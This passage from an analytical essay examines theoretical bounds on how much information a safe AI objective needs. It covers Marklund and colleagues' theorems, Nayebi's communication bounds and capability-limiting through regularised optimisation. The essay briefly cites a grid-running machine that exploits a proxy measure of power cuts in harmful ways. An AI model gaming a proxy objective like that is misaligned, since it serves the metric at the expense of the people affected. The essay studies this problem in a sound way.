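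A defender of the large requirement could reply that this only moves the difficulty into defining the features. The machine in the grid example found a harmful way to reduce the number of power cuts, even though a power cut seems a clear feature. A definition of "health" or "safety" that no capable machine could exploit might take far more than 10 bits.

Marklund and colleagues address generalisation in a second theorem, which assumes that outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p now measures how reliably a machine can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping needn't help, because if the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are always possible or impossible together, a group is as hard to reach as any one of its members.

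This is also an extreme case. Suppose a group contains 1,000 equally good outcomes, each independently possible in 1 per cent of environments. At least one of them will be possible in 99.996 per cent of environments, so dividing by p barely raises the bound. There are many ways to keep a city's lights on, and an accident that rules out one often leaves others open. The benefit of generalisation therefore depends on how often similar outcomes become impossible for the same reason.

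### Agreement among many people about many values

Another argument for large information requirements concerns communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N parties, including people and machines, who may start with different beliefs and who exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The parties must keep exchanging messages until, with high probability, any two of them have expected values for each objective that differ by at most ε.

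Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, every method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M N² log(1/ε).

Unlimited computing power doesn't change this. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a small set of objectives.

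The formula alone supports a weaker conclusion than this. With one person, one machine and an ε of 0.01, M N² log₂(1/ε) is about 27 bits per objective. Leaving aside the unknown constant factor, a million objectives would take a few megabytes. The requirement becomes unmanageable if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every state of the world needs its own. The bound also applies only to the worst case, so values with a convenient structure might require much less information.

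A stronger bound includes the number of possible states, D. It assumes that each bit of a message changes the odds between any two states by at most a fixed factor, and that the parties first reach a shared set of initial beliefs by a particular procedure. There are also technical conditions on what each party knows at the start. In the worst case, the number of bits is then at least proportional to

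M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about 10³⁰, which would rule out any such conversation unless ν were tiny. A machine that already shared most of a person's beliefs about the world would make ν smaller.

These bounds measure how closely a person and a machine agree on how good a plan is, but the two could agree to within ε and both be wrong. The bounds therefore don't establish how long a hint must be to identify a person's true reward.

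### Whether a short hint can be enough

The case for short hints and the case for large objectives can both be right. Marklund and colleagues assume that the proxy depends on r\* only through the designer's message. Suppose the learner also has background knowledge B, such as a library of human writing, and computes its proxy from B and the message. Together, these carry at most I(r\*;B) + k bits about r\*, so

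k ≥ I(r\*; r̂) − I(r\*; B).

If a safe proxy must contain 2,300 bits about r\* and the library supplies 2,280 of them, this inequality allows a 20-bit message. The proxy still needs all 2,300 bits, but most of them come from text people had already written for other reasons.

If the theorem's probabilities already take the library into account, the lower limit applies to the message itself. But the theorem then also requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent for a learner who has read everything people have written about what they want. This is hard to believe, because that writing describes general reasons for liking and disliking things.

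The two cases do conflict if the total is as large as Marklund and colleagues suggest. If a language model learns from 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that carry at most 16 bits each, the text contains at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, most of which have nothing to do with values. A million terabytes is 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, more than 16,000 times as much, and no short hint could make up the difference. Whether short hints can be enough therefore depends mainly on how much structure human values have.

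The hint also has to bring the right knowledge into the objective, because a learner can have knowledge that its objective doesn't use. The machine that runs the grid may be able to predict that people would hate a blackout and still raise the limits, because its proxy counts only power cuts. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the learner has the knowledge, but the hint picks out a category that doesn't match ours.

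### Limiting what the machine can do

Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the machine's capability instead of perfecting its objective. The machine starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best without any information. It may then shift the probabilities of these policies to increase its expected proxy reward, but it is penalised more the further it moves from the random choice. Each policy's probability becomes proportional to exp(λf), where f is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ sets how hard the machine optimises. At λ = 0, the machine ignores the proxy.

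They prove that, for any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information about r\* makes the machine do better than V₀ at some positive λ. The theorem assumes finite sets of policies and outcomes, and a positive probability that the policies at the starting point differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent noise, for a small positive η. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward initially grows at η times the average variance of the policies' true values.

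The gain can be very small. If there are two such policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and η is 0.1, the rate is 0.001 per unit of λ. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. A real proxy may have errors that are not independent noise, and a designer who can't measure r\* may not know when to stop raising λ.

Developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself or end its training early. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also restrict how useful the machine can be. They hope a machine could instead update its proxy while it works, by asking people about outcomes it is unsure of. In the example with 1,000 groups, a designer who could wait to see which group was available would need to provide 2.3 bits instead of 2,300. But the machine would have to ask before it acted, and the designer would have to understand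 the available outcomes well enough to answer. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.
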